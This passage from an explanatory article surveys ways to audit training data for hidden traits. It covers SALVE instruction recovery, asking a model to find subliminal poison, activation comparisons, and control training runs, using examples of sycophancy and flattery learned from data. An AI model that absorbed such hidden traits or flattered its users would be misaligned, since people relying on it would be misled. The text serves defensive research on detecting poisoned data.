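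One good run out of three is less impressive than 18 out of 20, but it may be enough for a warning. Random subsets gave generic instructions, so a single alarming one would justify a closer look. But the recovered instructions can be strange. One from the sycophancy data contained a promise to offer only compliments, followed by a digression into being judgmental about carbohydrates. An auditor who didn't know the data taught sycophancy would have to decide which part to take seriously.

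Another limit is that Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on datasets built to carry a trait, in most cases from a real instruction. An ordinary training set has many authors and teaches many things at once, so one short instruction may describe only the most obvious of them. For a set chosen by a quality scorer, the instruction might describe long, polished answers but omit a small rise in sycophancy. Hu and colleagues suggest splitting the data into parts and finding an instruction for each. SALVE also depends on a model's ability to describe its own learned vectors, and nobody understands that ability well.

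### Other ways to audit a whole set

The simplest audit is to give a capable model the dataset and ask what is wrong with it. *Subliminal learning across models* describes a discussion of such tests on data that was supposed to teach a model to be concise. When the prompt said only that the data might be poisoned and asked what the poison was, Claude found the hidden trait in one of three cases. An earlier test had identified all three, apparently with a prompt that explained subliminal learning. Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they are consistent with the view that an auditor does better with some idea of what to look for.

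Other audits examine the model after training. Hu and colleagues describe work that compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, since fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can leave clear traces of its subject in them. Some researchers build AI agents that question the trained model and can also read its training data. Others train an add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. These methods can detect traits that arise from how the data and training interact, which an audit of the data alone might miss, but the developer has to train the model first.

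The experiment by Zeng and colleagues can also serve as an audit. A developer trains one model on the selected set and another on a random set of the same size, then compares their behaviour. The random set serves as a control because fine-tuning on almost anything changes a model somewhat, and a developer who compared against the model before fine-tuning would attribute all of that change to selection. The audit takes at least one extra training run, and several if the developer wants to separate drift from noise.

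### When the auditor knows what to look for

Defenders of per-sample scores can point out that every trait in these experiments can be measured one example at a time, once someone has named it. Zeng and colleagues labelled refusals and agreement in individual responses. Aden-Ali and colleagues chose their subsets by scoring each preference pair for the target behaviour and keeping the highest-scoring pairs, which is top-k selection. An auditor who suspects the same behaviour could compute similar scores and find an unusually high average.

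This is a good reply to the claim that per-sample scores can't detect such traits, but the auditor still has to add the scores up. In the flattery example, a score of 0.3 for a single example would mean nothing, while the average push of 0.05 over 10,000 examples would be five standard errors above zero. Filtering by individual score would also be a clumsy remedy. About half of any pool leans slightly towards any given trait, so removing all those examples would waste good data and could push the model too far the other way. Balancing the set, as AAS does, would lose fewer good examples.

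The larger difficulty is knowing which trait to look for. Developers already know to check for refusals, length and flattery, and for these a few labels and a comparison with the pool should be enough. But nobody would have thought to check lists of numbers for a love of owls. An auditor could score a set for a thousand possible traits, but at the usual 5% threshold about 50 would look suspicious by chance. The threshold would have to be much stricter, and might then miss weak effects. A search like SALVE's can propose a few candidates, and the auditor can then use per-sample scores to test each one on examples the search did not use and to see which examples contribute most.
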